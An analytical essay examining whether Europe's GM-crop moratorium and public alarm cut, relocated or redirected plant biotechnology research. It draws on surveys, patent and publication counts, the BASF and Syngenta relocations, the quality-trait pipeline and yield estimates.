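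With so few respondents, the difference between large and small companies could easily be chance. The difference between companies and public research is too large to be easily explained by chance. It also fits the trial figures, since companies filed most of the notifications and had the most to lose if Europe would not buy their crops.

However, a multinational that dropped one of its dozens of GM projects would count the same as a small firm that dropped its only one. This alone could explain why large companies reported cancellations more often. Menrad nevertheless concluded that the moratorium had hit small firms hardest, because they often gave up such projects for lack of money and staff. That may be true, but showing it would require data on how much of each firm's work had stopped, which the cancellation rates don't measure.

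Companies also cancel research projects in ordinary times, because a gene doesn't work or a better idea comes along. The published results include no comparison with the four years before 1998, with American seed companies or with European firms working on medicines, so they don't show how many of the 37 companies would have cancelled something anyway. A project that a company moved to another country might also have been counted as cancelled.

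Other features of the survey could make the decline look too small. It covered organisations that were active in the field in early 2002, so it may have missed firms that had already given up biotechnology. It also would not have counted projects that managers considered but never started as cancellations. The 61% figure is good evidence that cancellations were common among European companies, but it can't be converted into a percentage fall in research.

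### The reasons respondents gave

The most common reasons were regulation and the market. Menrad reports that 16% to 21% of all respondents marked these two groups of reasons. The regulatory group included the unclear legal situation and unclear or high safety-testing requirements. The market group concerned uncertain sales because consumers and users did not accept GM products. CORDIS gives a slightly higher figure, with about 22% of respondents naming legal uncertainty as the main reason.

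These percentages seem low because they are shares of the full sample, and most respondents had not cancelled a project. Between 16% and 21% of the sample is 26 to 35 organisations. If only the 64 organisations that had cancelled a project answered this question, that is roughly 40% to 55% of them.

Financing, costs and feasibility also ranked fairly high. Few blamed intellectual property, the lack of a suitable partner or a shortage of experienced staff. Unlike private researchers, universities and public institutes tended to cite lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work. The Nature Biotechnology article took this as a sign that political hostility had affected research grants. That is plausible, but the answers would look the same if funding bodies had simply preferred other proposals.

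Respondents were explaining decisions made up to four years earlier, and they were talking to researchers who worked for the Commission while the EU was rewriting its GM law. Companies had good reason to stress bad regulation rather than any poor performance by their crops. The categories also overlap, since a firm worried about both the law and consumers might regard them as the same problem. The answers are useful evidence of what managers thought, or wanted the Commission to think, but weak evidence of how much each cause contributed.

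### Scientific papers

Papers are a better measure of public research, because universities and institutes publish most of what they find. Menrad cites a study by Thomas Reiss and Iciar Dominguez Lacasa that compared seven fields of European biotechnology, including diagnostics and treatments, animal biotechnology and industrial biotechnology. Plant biotechnology was the only one whose relative weight shrank significantly between 1995–96 and 1999–2000.

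This finding is about specialisation, or how much of its effort Europe put into one field compared with others. The total number of biotechnology papers grew strongly in every member state between 1991 and 2000. If plant papers had risen by 20% and the rest by 50%, for example, the relative weight of plant biotechnology would have fallen even though its scientists were publishing more. Menrad and Lheureux both wrote of "decreasing scientific output", but a fall in relative weight doesn't show that output decreased.

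The declarations of June 1999 also came too late to have much effect on papers published in 1999 or 2000, which mostly reported experiments that scientists had planned and paid for some years earlier. Menrad blames the unclear legal situation that emerged in the second half of the 1990s, which fits the timing a little better. The study would have had to run for several more years to capture the effect of the moratorium.

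Menrad was more worried that a closed market would eventually weaken the science behind it, leaving Europe short of knowledge if the law later improved. In *Performance of European Member States in biotechnology*, Reiss, Hinze and Dominguez Lacasa (2004) found that scientific and commercial performance were strongly related across 14 member states. But this could be because good science produces successful companies, so it doesn't show that losing sales harms laboratories.

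Publication slowed in North America too. *Thirty years of plant transformation technology development* (Vain, 2007) used 4,545 publication records to track papers that developed the technique of making transgenic plants, and describes a dramatic expansion in the 1980s. Afterwards, the number of papers stagnated or fell everywhere except Asia, particularly in Western Europe and North America, according to a summary by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops (*Upward Trend in Asian Publications on Transgenic Technology*, 2007). The United States and Canada had no moratorium, so at least some of the European slowdown probably had causes that were not specific to Europe.

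An earlier analysis by Vain, which appears in GMWatch's *Development of GM crops stagnating* (2005), found that publications on GM crops and their applications were still rising, while those on the underlying technology had been flat since 1995. By 2003 Asia was publishing as many papers on genetically modified plants as Western Europe or North America. Sawahel reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that the remaining difference between the three regions was how often other scientists cited their papers.

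A more recent count also suggests that Europe has lost ground to Asia. In *Bibliometric‐Based Analysis of Global Trends and Collaborative Networks in Plant Genetic Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 2,613 papers from China between 1994 and 2024, 904 from the United States and 548 from India. No European country was in the top three. But their search required particular phrases in the title or abstract, so it missed many papers about the same plants. They also counted European countries separately, so Europe's combined total could still be larger than India's or even America's.

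### What held up

European plant science as a whole shows no sign of a collapse. According to the magazine Lab Times (2007), European scientists contributed to about 45,000 articles in plant science journals between 1999 and 2005, and American scientists to about 45% fewer. These articles cover much more than genetic modification. But the most-cited work was on RNA interference, a process by which cells switch genes off, and the same kind of molecular plant laboratories work on both.

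Laboratory work on GM crops also continued. The survey team found that companies, universities and public institutes were running a broad range of projects, mostly on vegetables, cereals, the main field crops and model plants such as tobacco. About 39% of the laboratory projects concerned quality traits, compared with 18% of field-trial notifications, so scientists were studying many kinds of plants that developers rarely tested outdoors. *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, a Fraunhofer Institute statement on CORDIS, called the development pipeline "chock-full".

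A full pipeline in 2002 doesn't rule out a fall in laboratory work, because the team had no comparable count from before 1998. A new GM plant took 8 to 12 years to develop, so projects begun in more hopeful times would still have been under way. The Fraunhofer statement also predicted a surge of field tests once the new directive was in force, but the recovery reached less than half of the old peak.

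Public money continued to support some research on GM organisms. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) covers 50 projects from 2001 to 2010, mostly on safety and risk. Some of this work required skills that developers of new crops also need. Joyce Tait, who directed a social-science centre on genomics at Edinburgh University, complained in 2003 that it was "very difficult to see anything" in the EU programme that encouraged research on the science itself. Tait thought the Commission was reluctant to propose such work because the European Parliament would have to approve it.

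Universities and public institutes were the least affected group in the 2002 survey, with about three quarters reporting no cancelled projects. Some public bodies withdrew later. *French researcher halts development of GMO crops* (de La Hamaide, 2010) reported in October 2010 that INRA, a French farm research institute with more than 1,800 researchers, had stopped developing new GM varieties. "We have no research on GMO innovation anymore, none," its president, Marion Guillou, told Reuters. INRA still assessed GM plants and worked on improving them, but it had turned to conventional breeding for new varieties.

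## Did the research stop, move abroad or change direction?

A company that stops testing GM crops in Europe may have ended the research, moved it to another country or put its scientists to work on something else. The European trial register shows the same fall in trials in all three cases, but the effects on research worldwide are very different.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the loss depends on what is counted. Suppose a region loses 100 GM crop projects and 60 of them reappear abroad. The world has then lost 40 projects, or 60 if the foreign laboratories had to drop 20 of their own to make room. If the region's scientists start 50 conventional breeding projects instead, the region has still lost 100 GM projects, but only 50 plant research projects overall.

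Nobody has counted how many GM projects stopped, moved abroad or changed direction. The available evidence is company announcements, patents and the subjects public funders chose to support.

### BASF's move to North Carolina

The best-documented move is by the German chemical company BASF. On 16 January 2012 it announced that it would move the headquarters of its subsidiary BASF Plant Science, which employed about 840 people, from Limburgerhof in Germany to the outskirts of Raleigh, North Carolina. *BASF moves GM division out of Europe* (2012), a page on the campaign site GMWatch, carries the company's full statement. In it Stefan Marcinowski, a BASF board member, said that most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe still did not accept the technology, so it made no business sense to keep investing in crops meant only for European fields.

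BASF stopped developing six such crops: three starch potatoes for industry (Amflora, Amadea and Modena), two potatoes that resist the disease late blight (Fortuna and another starch potato), and a wheat that resists fungal disease. Amflora had taken 13 years to win EU approval, according to Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012), and its German test sites had needed constant guards.

BASF kept some of its research in Europe. It promised to strengthen its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, and Peter Eckes, the subsidiary's president, praised the research institutes and universities in both cities. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) quotes a separate statement in which Eckes blamed the "socio-political climate" and the regulatory conditions for the decision, but denied that BASF was leaving Europe completely. European opposition had made the crops unsaleable in Europe, but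 European scientists were still just as useful for work on crops that BASF could sell elsewhere.

News reports did not make this clear. Deutsche Welle wrote that BASF was ending all its GM plant development in Europe and moving it to the United States, and Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations* also reported that the research operations were moving. Both put the loss at about 140 jobs, while Eurofound's *BASF Plant Biotechnology, Offshoring/Delocalisation in Germany* (2012), a factsheet from an EU agency, listed up to 200 job losses in Germany alone.

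BASF's own statement explains the difference. The company planned to reduce its plant science posts at Limburgerhof from 157 to 11 and to close two smaller sites, at Gatersleben in Germany (57 posts) and Svalöv in Sweden (6 posts). It would transfer 123 posts to its other plant science sites, "mainly Raleigh", and eliminate 78 over two years. The net loss in Europe would be 140 posts, whereas Eurofound's 200 is roughly the number of German posts that would either move or disappear.

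Europe lost 140 posts, and the company as a whole lost 78. If all 78 cuts fell in Europe, about 62 posts left the continent and about 61 moved to other European sites, presumably Ghent and Berlin. Both figures are approximate, because the losses at the three sites add up to 209 posts, eight more than the transfers and cuts together. Much of the staff moved, but BASF stopped work on the six crops, which it had designed for Europe, and did not take them to America.

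A month later, BASF (2012) announced a 33-million-dollar expansion of its site in North Carolina, where its plant science subsidiary had worked since 1998. The expansion was for insecticide research as well as plant biotechnology. BASF kept its approval applications for the potatoes going for another year, but BASF (2013) announced that the company was giving those up as well. The company also ended a project on more nutritious maize and added maize to the crops in its research on fungal resistance. BASF had thus dropped its fungus-resistant wheat for Europe but was extending the search for that trait to maize.

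Moving did not protect the research for long. By February 2016 BASF Plant Science had about 700 research and development staff, and BASF decided to cut 350 of these posts after what it called a regular review of its projects (BASF 2016). About 180 of the cuts were in Europe and 140 in North America, and the company also closed field sites in Hawaii, India and Puerto Rico. The European cuts show how much research had stayed behind in 2012. The North American cuts suggest that not every post moved across the Atlantic counts as research saved, because the new location had its own commercial pressures.

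### Syngenta, Monsanto and the mergers

Syngenta had made a similar move eight years earlier. In the summer of 2004 it announced that it would end GM crop research at Jealott's Hill, its large research centre in Berkshire, and cut about 130 jobs, 100 of them scientific. The work went to North Carolina, where the company already did about two thirds of its biotechnology research, according to Davies in *Syngenta plans to transfer GM research to the US*.

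Friends of the Earth called the move a sign that the industry recognised Britain's overwhelming opposition to GM food. Syngenta's spokesman denied this, telling Davies that negative feeling in Britain and the difficulty of running field trials there were "not significant drivers" of the decision. The company wanted its research next to the people who registered its products, in the strongest market for them, North America. But public alarm was one reason the European market was so weak, so it may still have contributed indirectly to the move. Syngenta had also given up trials of disease-resistant wheat in Germany after opponents repeatedly destroyed the fields, according to a November 2004 article on the seed-industry site SeedQuest.

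British academics expected the damage to spread. Syngenta had paid for much of the plant science in British universities, and Michael Wilson, a professor of plant biology at Warwick University, predicted that everyone not close to retirement would leave the country. Times Higher Education's *UK looses its last major biotech presence* (2004) quotes him along with Anthony Trewavas of Edinburgh University, who had noticed fewer students choosing molecular courses. Although others warned that GM research in Britain was over, Rothamsted Research, a British farm science institute, was still working on GM crops in 2012, when Chemistry World interviewed its director about BASF. But we can infer little from that about how many scientists left, and neither professor gave figures.

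The Times Higher Education article describes Syngenta as the last large company with significant GM crop research in Britain, after cutbacks by Monsanto, DuPont and Bayer. Monsanto's best-known departure does not really belong among these cutbacks, because the company gave a commercial reason for it. In October 2003 Monsanto put its European cereal seed business up for sale, including the headquarters near Cambridge and breeding stations in France, Germany and the Czech Republic. According to its statement, reproduced in Scoop's *Monsanto Exits From European Cereals Business*, Monsanto had bought the business in 1998 hoping to sell hybrid wheat, but the hybrids had failed.

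These sites bred conventional crops, and Monsanto said that it did all its GM research in the United States, so the sale moved no GM research. The company was also short of money. *Monsanto retreats from Europe* (Smith 2003), a BBC report, put its loss for the previous quarter at $188 million and attributed this to a legal settlement and the expiry of its patent on the weedkiller Roundup. Industry experts also blamed the cost of keeping researchers in markets where Monsanto could not sell GM crops. A spokeswoman told The Independent that Monsanto was "obviously frustrated" by Europe's slowness, but that the sale was part of a larger global change. Alarm may have made the company less patient with a failing business.

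Mergers, rather than public alarm, could explain the closures. According to the UN World Intellectual Property Organization's *World Intellectual Property Report 2019*, mergers had reduced 30 seed and farm chemical firms to six by 2001. Merged companies often close one of two laboratories doing similar work, whatever the public thinks.

Novartis and AstraZeneca created Syngenta in 2000 from their farming divisions, and its North Carolina laboratory dates to 1984, according to NCBiotech's *Syngenta Makes Way for Growth*. With two biotechnology sites, the company would probably have favoured North Carolina, which was larger and closer to most of its customers, even if Europeans had been indifferent to GM food. But the merger alone doesn't explain why Jealott's Hill lost its GM work and gained money for other things. Farmers Weekly's *Another blow for plant science* reported £10 million of new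 investment there, and the site went on to specialise in farm chemicals. Syngenta was reorganising its research by subject, and it put its GM crop research where it could sell the crops.

Mergers are a poor explanation for BASF's move. BASF was building up its European plant science while the EU was halting approvals. It formed a joint venture with a German plant genetics institute in 1998 and bought 40% of a Swedish seed company in 1999, according to WIPO's list of industry deals. The company waited more than a decade for a European market before giving up, and it cited European opposition as its reason. The evidence that alarm caused relocation is therefore strong for BASF, mixed for Syngenta and weak for Monsanto.

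### What patents show

Patents cover the whole industry over several decades, while company announcements cover only a few firms, which choose what to say. WIPO measured plant biotechnology as a share of all the patents that applicants from each region filed. The American and European shares rose more or less together until the late 1990s. From 1997 the American share pulled ahead, while the European share stayed about level or fell somewhat.

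WIPO thinks that EU regulation has "arguably had a cooling effect" on research but that it is difficult to say conclusively whether the moratorium caused the gap. The EU was still approving crops in early 1998, and a patent filed in 1997 rests on earlier research, so the moratorium can't have started the gap, though it may have widened it. A shorter WIPO web article dates the start of the gap to 1995 and wrongly puts the moratorium in the mid-1990s, which makes the two seem to coincide. A region's share of patents can stay flat while its number of patents grows, so the measure doesn't show that European research collapsed.

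Europe trails the United States in the rest of biotechnology too. In 2020 the United States had 39% of all biotechnology patents, the EU 18% and China 10%, according to figures from the EU's Joint Research Centre quoted by the industry association EuropaBio. More than 96% of the biotechnology patents the centre analysed were medical or industrial, and Europeans had always viewed the medical uses favourably. Some of Europe's weakness in crop patents may therefore have causes other than alarm about food.

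The best regional figures for gene editing are in the European Commission's *Supporting innovation in the EU bioeconomy through intellectual property protection* (2025), a study by the consultancy Technopolis. It used a database of about 1,250 scientific studies in which researchers had edited a crop to give it a potentially useful trait. Researchers in China had carried out 560 of these, compared with 187 in the United States and 147 in the EU. Between August 2022 and April 2025, the number of traits under study rose by 62% in the EU, from 77 to 125, and by 87% in the rest of the world, from 469 to 875. Research on gene-edited plants was growing fast in the EU, under a law that treated them like older GM crops, but it was growing faster elsewhere.

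China also leads in CRISPR patents, which cover medical as well as plant uses. Applicants first filed almost half of the world's CRISPR inventions there, but they extended fewer than 10% of those filings to other countries. The ranking is different at the European Patent Office. Applicants from its member states, which include Switzerland and Britain, filed 59% of its plant biotechnology applications in 2025, according to the office's *Insight into plant biotechnology*.

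| What is counted | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of useful traits in gene-edited crops, to April 2025 | 12% (EU) | 15% | 45% |
| Plant biotechnology applications at the European Patent Office, 2025 | 59% (member states) | 30% | 2% |
| All biotechnology patents, 2020 | 18% (EU) | 39% | 10% |

Europe can appear to lead or lag depending on which row a writer quotes. Inventors usually file first at home and pay for protection abroad only where they expect to sell or license something. In *Is there a case to be made for a global patent system?*, Cottier, Foltea and Jost (2012) found a clear relationship between a country's biotechnology rules and whether companies chose to patent there. A fall in filings at a European office may therefore mean that companies expected to sell less in Europe, even if they were inventing as much as before.

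Patents are also a poor guide to where scientists work. WIPO warns that large multinationals typically name only their headquarters as the applicant. Unless a patent count uses the inventors' addresses, it can list a discovery made in Syngenta's North Carolina laboratory as Swiss, and it may miss the kind of research flight that Busquin complained about.

Much research is never patented. European breeders told the Technopolis team that they might not patent gene-edited plants. A breeder has to apply early and then spend 8 to 15 years developing the variety, so only about 5 to 12 years of protection remain once it is on sale. Being first to market can be worth as much as a patent, because competitors need several years to grow enough seed. Patent counts can track a region's share of commercially promising inventions over a long period. They don't measure spending or staffing, and they don't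 distinguish a project that stopped from one kept secret.

### From new crops to safety tests and conventional breeding

Public alarm created work for some scientists. ISAAA's *EC Report on "A Decade of EU-funded GMO Research"* (2010) describes the EU's 50 projects on GM organisms, in which teams studied effects on the environment, the safety of GM food, and ways to assess and manage risk. The teams found no scientific evidence that GM organisms pose higher risks to the environment, food or animal feed than conventional plants and organisms.

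Europeans had been asking about exactly these risks, so alarm very probably influenced the choice of subjects. But some of the money went to developing plants. In one of a group of projects on materials and biofuels, scientists used a robotic system to test large numbers of plants for cell walls that are easier to break down into fuel. It is unclear whether the safety projects replaced research on new crops or added to it, because nobody knows what the EU would have funded if the public had been less alarmed.

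Many European biotechnology firms also turned from farming to medicines and biofuels, while others moved their research abroad, according to a study by the US Department of Agriculture's Foreign Agricultural Service, cited by WIPO. Universities and public institutes continued basic research in plant genetics, although their results had little chance of reaching the European market.

Plant breeders could also use the new genetics without modifying any genes. In marker-assisted breeding, scientists find a stretch of DNA that plants usually inherit together with a useful gene. Breeders then cross plants in the ordinary way, test the seedlings for this marker and keep the ones that have it. They don't have to wait for the plants to mature before choosing, and the resulting crop needs no GM approval.

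Patents suggest some shift in this direction. The German government monitors biological patents at the European Patent Office and picks out those that involve crossing, hybrid breeding, markers or mutagenesis. These made up about 21% of applications in 2013, and the Technopolis study reports that their share almost doubled in less than ten years. But about three quarters of the applications still concerned GM organisms in some way, and the total fell from 259 in 2020 to 219 in 2021, so a rising share may not mean many more inventions. Most conventional breeding doesn't appear in the count, because the office no longer grants patents on plants produced purely by crossing and selection.

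Alarm may not have caused the shift. Markers save breeders time in any country, so breeders would have wanted them even if Europe had welcomed GM crops. The clearest sign that plant research continued in other forms in Europe is that breeding companies spend an average of 16% of their turnover on research and development, which the European Patent Office compares to the pharmaceutical industry.

### A cleaner test: radiation scanners

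The history of GM crops makes it hard to tell whether public concern redirected research, because opinion, law and the market all changed within a few years. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a case in which concern rose suddenly and for a known reason.

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture. The hospital had set the scanners incorrectly, and the regulator later concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules. Over the next two years the New York Times alone published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation. Surveys suggest that many more patients and doctors associated CT scans with cancer after the scandal than before it.

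Galasso and Luo sorted American patents on X-ray equipment into two groups. Eight categories covered ways of reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and dose control, and 132 covered everything else, such as better images. For each group the economists compared the yearly number of patents per category before and after the scandal, and then subtracted one change from the other:

effect = (change in safety patents) − (change in other patents)

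This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. By this estimate, the scandal added 1.78 patents a year in each safety category to the 1.63 there would have been without it, an increase of about 110%.

Companies might have moved engineers to safety work from other scanner projects, which would lower patenting in the comparison group and exaggerate the effect. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the comparison with unrelated devices, such as artificial joints, and with scanners that use no radiation. Most of the estimated increases were between 56% and 87%. The strictest comparison, which left out every company active in both fields, gave an increase of 36%. Patenting on other features of X-ray equipment stayed roughly level, so the new safety work does not seem to have displaced work on those features.

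Manufacturers' applications to sell new radiation devices also rose, by about 30% relative to other medical devices, although the regulator was taking longer to approve them. The statistical evidence for this increase is weaker than for the patents. Nearly all the growth came from applications that mentioned the radiation dose. Some of the improvements were simple, such as an alarm for excessive doses. Others used a method of constructing images that engineers had shelved in the 1970s because it took 45 minutes to produce a single slice. With modern computers, the method could reduce the dose by up to 90%.

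Meanwhile doctors became more careful. High-radiation scans for older Americans fell by about 20% relative to other scans, yet hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Public concern had reduced use of the technology while increasing invention.

Galasso and Luo's theory suggests why European GM crops followed a different course from scanners. They expect concern to increase invention overall when engineers can still make a product much safer, and to reduce it when the product is already about as safe as science allows. Scanner makers had plenty of room for improvement. Developers of GM crops had some. For example, they could stop using the antibiotic-resistance genes that the EU wanted to phase out. But if GM crops were no riskier than others, as researchers in the EU's 50 projects concluded, there was little danger left to remove.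 Many opponents also objected to genetic modification as such, and developers could satisfy them only by avoiding it, as breeders who used markers did.

Buyers also behaved differently. Hospitals still needed scanners and were willing to pay for safer ones, whereas supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost. In an earlier study of medical implants, Galasso and Luo found that suppliers of plastics behaved more like the supermarkets. When their risk of being sued suddenly rose, they limited what they sold to implant makers, and invention in implants then fell sharply.

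## What was never brought to market, and what was it worth?

When a company moves its research from Germany to North Carolina, research falls in Europe but not necessarily worldwide. The clearest worldwide decline after 1998 was in quality traits, which are meant to benefit processors and consumers. Companies kept selling farmers in the Americas crops that resist insects or survive weedkiller, but of several hundred projects to change a crop's oil, ripening or nutrients, only five had reached the market by 2004. It is uncertain how much Europe contributed to this. The value of the missing crops is also uncertain, because the best estimates of the value of genetic modification cover crops that farmers already grow.

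### 560 projects and five products

Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett published the main study of these missing crops in the journal Nature Biotechnology in 2009, and added details in 2010. Graff and Zilberman are agricultural economists and Bennett is a plant scientist. They traced 560 quality-trait projects from 1987 to 2004 and recorded how far each one got. (A press release, UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, gives the number as 558.)

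| Stage | Projects that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 560 | – |
| First field trials | 383 | 68% |
| Advanced field trials | 47 | 12% |
| Application to regulators | 14 | 30% |
| Market | 5 | 36% |

Fewer than one project in a hundred became a product. The steepest drop came after the first field trials, where 336 of 383 projects stopped. At that point a developer learns whether the plant performs outdoors as it did in the greenhouse, and must decide whether to pay for larger trials and safety data. This count does not separate plants that failed from plants that nobody expected to sell. Some projects had too little time to reach the market, since a GM plant begun in 1999 could hardly have been on sale by 2004.

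Work on quality traits grew until about 1998, levelled off and then declined. Private companies' late-stage work shrank, while early-stage work in universities and public institutes kept growing. If scientists had run out of promising genes, early-stage work should have shrunk too. The obstacle therefore seems to have come between the laboratory and the market.

Zilberman told UC Davis that the drop "seems to be most closely linked to the halting of regulatory approvals" in Europe and its repercussions for regulators in other countries. On this reading, regulators were reacting to the early pest-control crops, but their response also affected crops with quality traits. Bennett added that people in the field had hoped these products would benefit the public directly and improve its opinion of genetic modification. If they are right, alarm about the first GM crops helped to hold back the products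 most likely to have reduced that alarm.

### How much the European halt explains

Some of the decline had begun earlier. According to Menrad, the share of EU field-trial notifications for quality traits rose until the mid-1990s and then fell fairly steadily, to 12% in 2001. Developers were already turning towards input traits while the EU was still approving crops. But the total number of notifications grew until 1998, so the number of quality-trait trials may not have fallen until later.

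Consumer products had also failed for reasons unrelated to Europe. In 1994 the Californian company Calgene began selling the Flavr Savr, a tomato that softened more slowly after picking. It was off the market by 1997, mainly because Calgene could not grow and ship it at a profit. Parisi, Tillie and Rodríguez-Cerezo (2016) report in *The global pipeline of GM crops out to 2020* that a long-life GM tomato from China also disappeared some time between 2008 and 2014, and they suspect unfavourable market conditions. The British tomato purée is evidence on the other side, since shops stopped reordering it during the controversy.

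Mergers may also explain why some products never reached the market. In *Transgenic Seed Platforms*, Moss (2009) describes how takeovers gradually eliminated the independent regional seed companies of the United States, while a few firms built up large holdings of patented technology. Moss asks whether Monsanto, the dominant firm, had used its market power to shut out rivals and so slowed innovation. A small company with a better-tasting tomato needs access to patented methods and good seed varieties, and it may not get either. The mergers happened in the same years as the European halt, so timing alone cannot separate the two explanations.

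A success rate below 1% is also hard to judge without a comparison, either with input-trait projects that began in the same years or with quality-trait projects under a regulator that kept approving crops.

The Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of the study. The industry wanted lighter regulation, so readers have reason to scrutinize the study's conclusion that regulation was to blame. The counts are less suspect because field trials and applications leave public records.

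Consumer refusal explains why quality traits suffered most better than the missing approvals do, since the halt applied to all GM crops. Graff and his colleagues, however, emphasize regulation. A farmer pays for insect-resistant maize because it saves trouble in the field, and the harvest can go into the same silo as everybody else's. Maize with better oil earns a higher price only if somebody keeps it separate all the way to the factory and a food company is willing to use it, and food companies selling in Europe were removing GM ingredients. Europe probably deepened a decline that also had other causes, but Graff and his colleagues' data do not show how large its part was.

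### The Joint Research Centre's list

In a 2004 survey, Graff and his colleagues also identified 49 quality traits that developers expected to bring to market by 2015. The EU's Joint Research Centre responded in *International Trade and the Global Pipeline of New GM Crops* (2010), praising them for cautioning that only a fraction of the 49 would probably reach the market. The Centre's own list had 91 new GM crops due between 2009 and 2015, of which only 18 had quality traits.

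The two forecasts agree better than they seem to. Graff's group expected 21 of its 49 traits to reach the market between 2010 and 2015, close to the Centre's 18. The Centre also showed that four fifths of the coming crops had other traits, mostly for farmers, so the worldwide pipeline was far from empty, although one part of it had shrunk.

In 2014, Parisi and colleagues checked what had become of the crops on the Centre's list. Their figures add up to 97 crops that were in late development or beyond in 2008 but farmers were not yet growing commercially.

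| Position in 2014 | Crops |
|---|---|
| In commercial cultivation | 12 |
| Approved in at least one country but not on sale | 15 |
| Under review by regulators | 5 |
| Still in late development | 13 |
| Dropped | 7 |
| No information | 45 |

Parisi and colleagues assume that many of the untraceable projects had ended, "as frequently happens". The possible reasons they give are poor markets, plants that performed worse than expected when grown on a large scale, a hostile public, and regulatory costs that the developer could not afford. They do not say how often each applied.

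New projects more than replaced the lost ones, and the whole list, including crops already on sale, grew from 130 in 2008 to 222 in 2014. Multinationals still dominated the crops on the market, but small firms and public institutes accounted for 30 of the 38 crops that were new to the regulatory stage. Many of the new developers were in the United States, India and China, and ten African countries were working on GM crops of their own. Developers in poorer countries put more effort into food cereals, fruit and vegetables than those in rich countries did.

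Late-stage GM research was therefore growing worldwide while European field trials were heading for their second collapse. The comparison starts only in 2008, so it cannot rule out a worldwide dip in the decade before. The mix of traits had not changed much. In the 2014 table, roughly 40 of the 222 crops (a little under a fifth) had a quality trait, about the same proportion as in the Centre's earlier forecast. Quality traits were more common among the youngest projects, as they had been in Graff's data.

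### How one region's refusal travels

Farmers deliver grain to the same silos and traders mix the contents, so traces of one variety turn up in shipments of another. *Global pipeline of new GM crops* (Stein and Rodríguez-Cerezo, 2009) explains that when countries approve crops at different times, an importing country that has not approved a crop and tolerates none of it may reject a whole cargo over a trace. The exporter bears the loss, even on grain from farmers who never planted the crop. Exporters and farmers' groups therefore have a reason to keep a variety out of their own country until their main customers have approved it.

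Monsanto bred a spring wheat that survives the herbicide glyphosate and applied for approval in the United States and Canada, which export much of their wheat. Foreign buyers, including Europeans and Japanese, did not want it. Many North American growers opposed the launch because they feared these buyers would then refuse their ordinary wheat too. Monsanto shelved the crop in May 2004, before any regulator had turned it down.

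The growers mostly feared losing customers, rather than the wheat itself. Some of those customers were worried about the wheat, or about how worried shoppers would react. Europe's alarm thus helped to stop a crop in countries that had no moratorium. But Japanese buyers had their own objections, and Monsanto also pointed out that North American farmers were planting less spring wheat.

Wheat was more exposed than soya or maize because people eat most of it directly, whereas most soya and maize goes to animals. The effect has lasted. *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024) gives consumer concern as one reason why companies and countries have held back GM wheat and rice. Few governments allow either crop, according to ISAAA figures cited in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues,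 2025).

| Crop | Countries that allow growing | Countries that allow imports |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 21 | 24 |
| Maize | 21 | 31 |
| Soybean | 15 | 28 |
| Potato | 4 | 14 |
| Rice | 4 | 12 |
| Wheat | 2 | 7 |

Cotton provides a test of whether fear of losing food markets holds GM crops back. It is grown mainly for fibre, and growers can export GM cotton without special permission. If the trade explanation is right, GM cotton should have spread most easily, and it did. *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) estimates that the world has realised most of the potential of GM cotton but less than half that of GM maize, and attributes the difference to regulation.

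Governments outside Europe reacted to the same pressure. Hansen and Wingender report that Mexico permitted GM soya in 2012 but immediately withdrew permission because honey producers feared for their exports to the EU. (Bees can carry pollen from GM soya into honey.) They also cite the political scientist Robert Paarlberg's finding that many African governments banned GM crops out of concern for their farm exports to Europe. In Romania, according to Noack and colleagues, farmers grew herbicide-resistant soya on about 80% of the soya area by 2006, but had to stop when the country joined the EU in 2007.

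Export fears explain less in Asia. China banned the growing of GM soya while importing about a third of the world's soya, much of it genetically modified, so it was hardly protecting soya exports. India has allowed farmers to plant GM cotton on a huge scale but not GM maize. Domestic opposition and national politics probably mattered more in both countries, though campaigners there could draw on arguments and organisations from Europe.

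The speed of approval also made a difference. In Bolivia and Colombia, developers could run field trials while officials assessed the risks, and both countries authorised GM crops before opposition spread from Europe. Peruvian law required the trials and the risk assessment to be done one after the other. By the time a crop was ready for approval, the opposition had reached Peru, and the attempt to introduce the crop failed.

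### What existing crops have done for harvests

Hansen and Wingender have made the most ambitious estimate of what GM crops have added to harvests, and of what bans have cost. Farmers who choose GM seed may be better farmers to begin with, and countries that approve it may be improving their agriculture in other ways. To deal with this, the two economists compared 60 crops in 120 countries between 1986 and 2019, using a method called triple differences:

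effect = (change in GM crops' yields − change in other crops' yields, in countries that approved) − (the same difference in countries that did not)

Wheat and rice, which had no GM varieties on sale, show how a country's farming was changing regardless of GM crops. Countries that banned GM crops show the same for maize or cotton. Before approval, yields had followed the same trend in the countries with bans and the countries that went on to approve GM crops. Ten years after approval, yields of the approved crops were about 40% higher than these comparisons would predict.

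The yield gains behind that average differ greatly between rich and poor countries. Most GM crops raise yields only by reducing losses to pests and weeds, so they help most where the climate is warm and farmers have few other ways to control either. By this estimate, GM maize would raise national maize yields in a country like India by 64% within ten years. In a country like the United States, only cotton yields rise. American farmers plant the other GM crops because they make pest and weed control cheaper.

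Hansen and Wingender then estimated how much the world would have harvested in 2019 without GM crops, and how much it would have harvested without bans on them.

| Crop | World output without GM varieties | World output without bans |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 33% lower | 13% higher |
| Maize | 7% lower | 28% higher |
| Rapeseed | 2% lower | 26% higher |
| Soybean | 5% lower | 4% higher |

GM crops added about $39 billion to the value of farm output in 2019, and bans prevented a further $69 billion. Sub-Saharan Africa lost the most from the bans. Without the GM crops, farmers would have needed 3.4% more cropland, an area the size of Spain, to grow the same amount.

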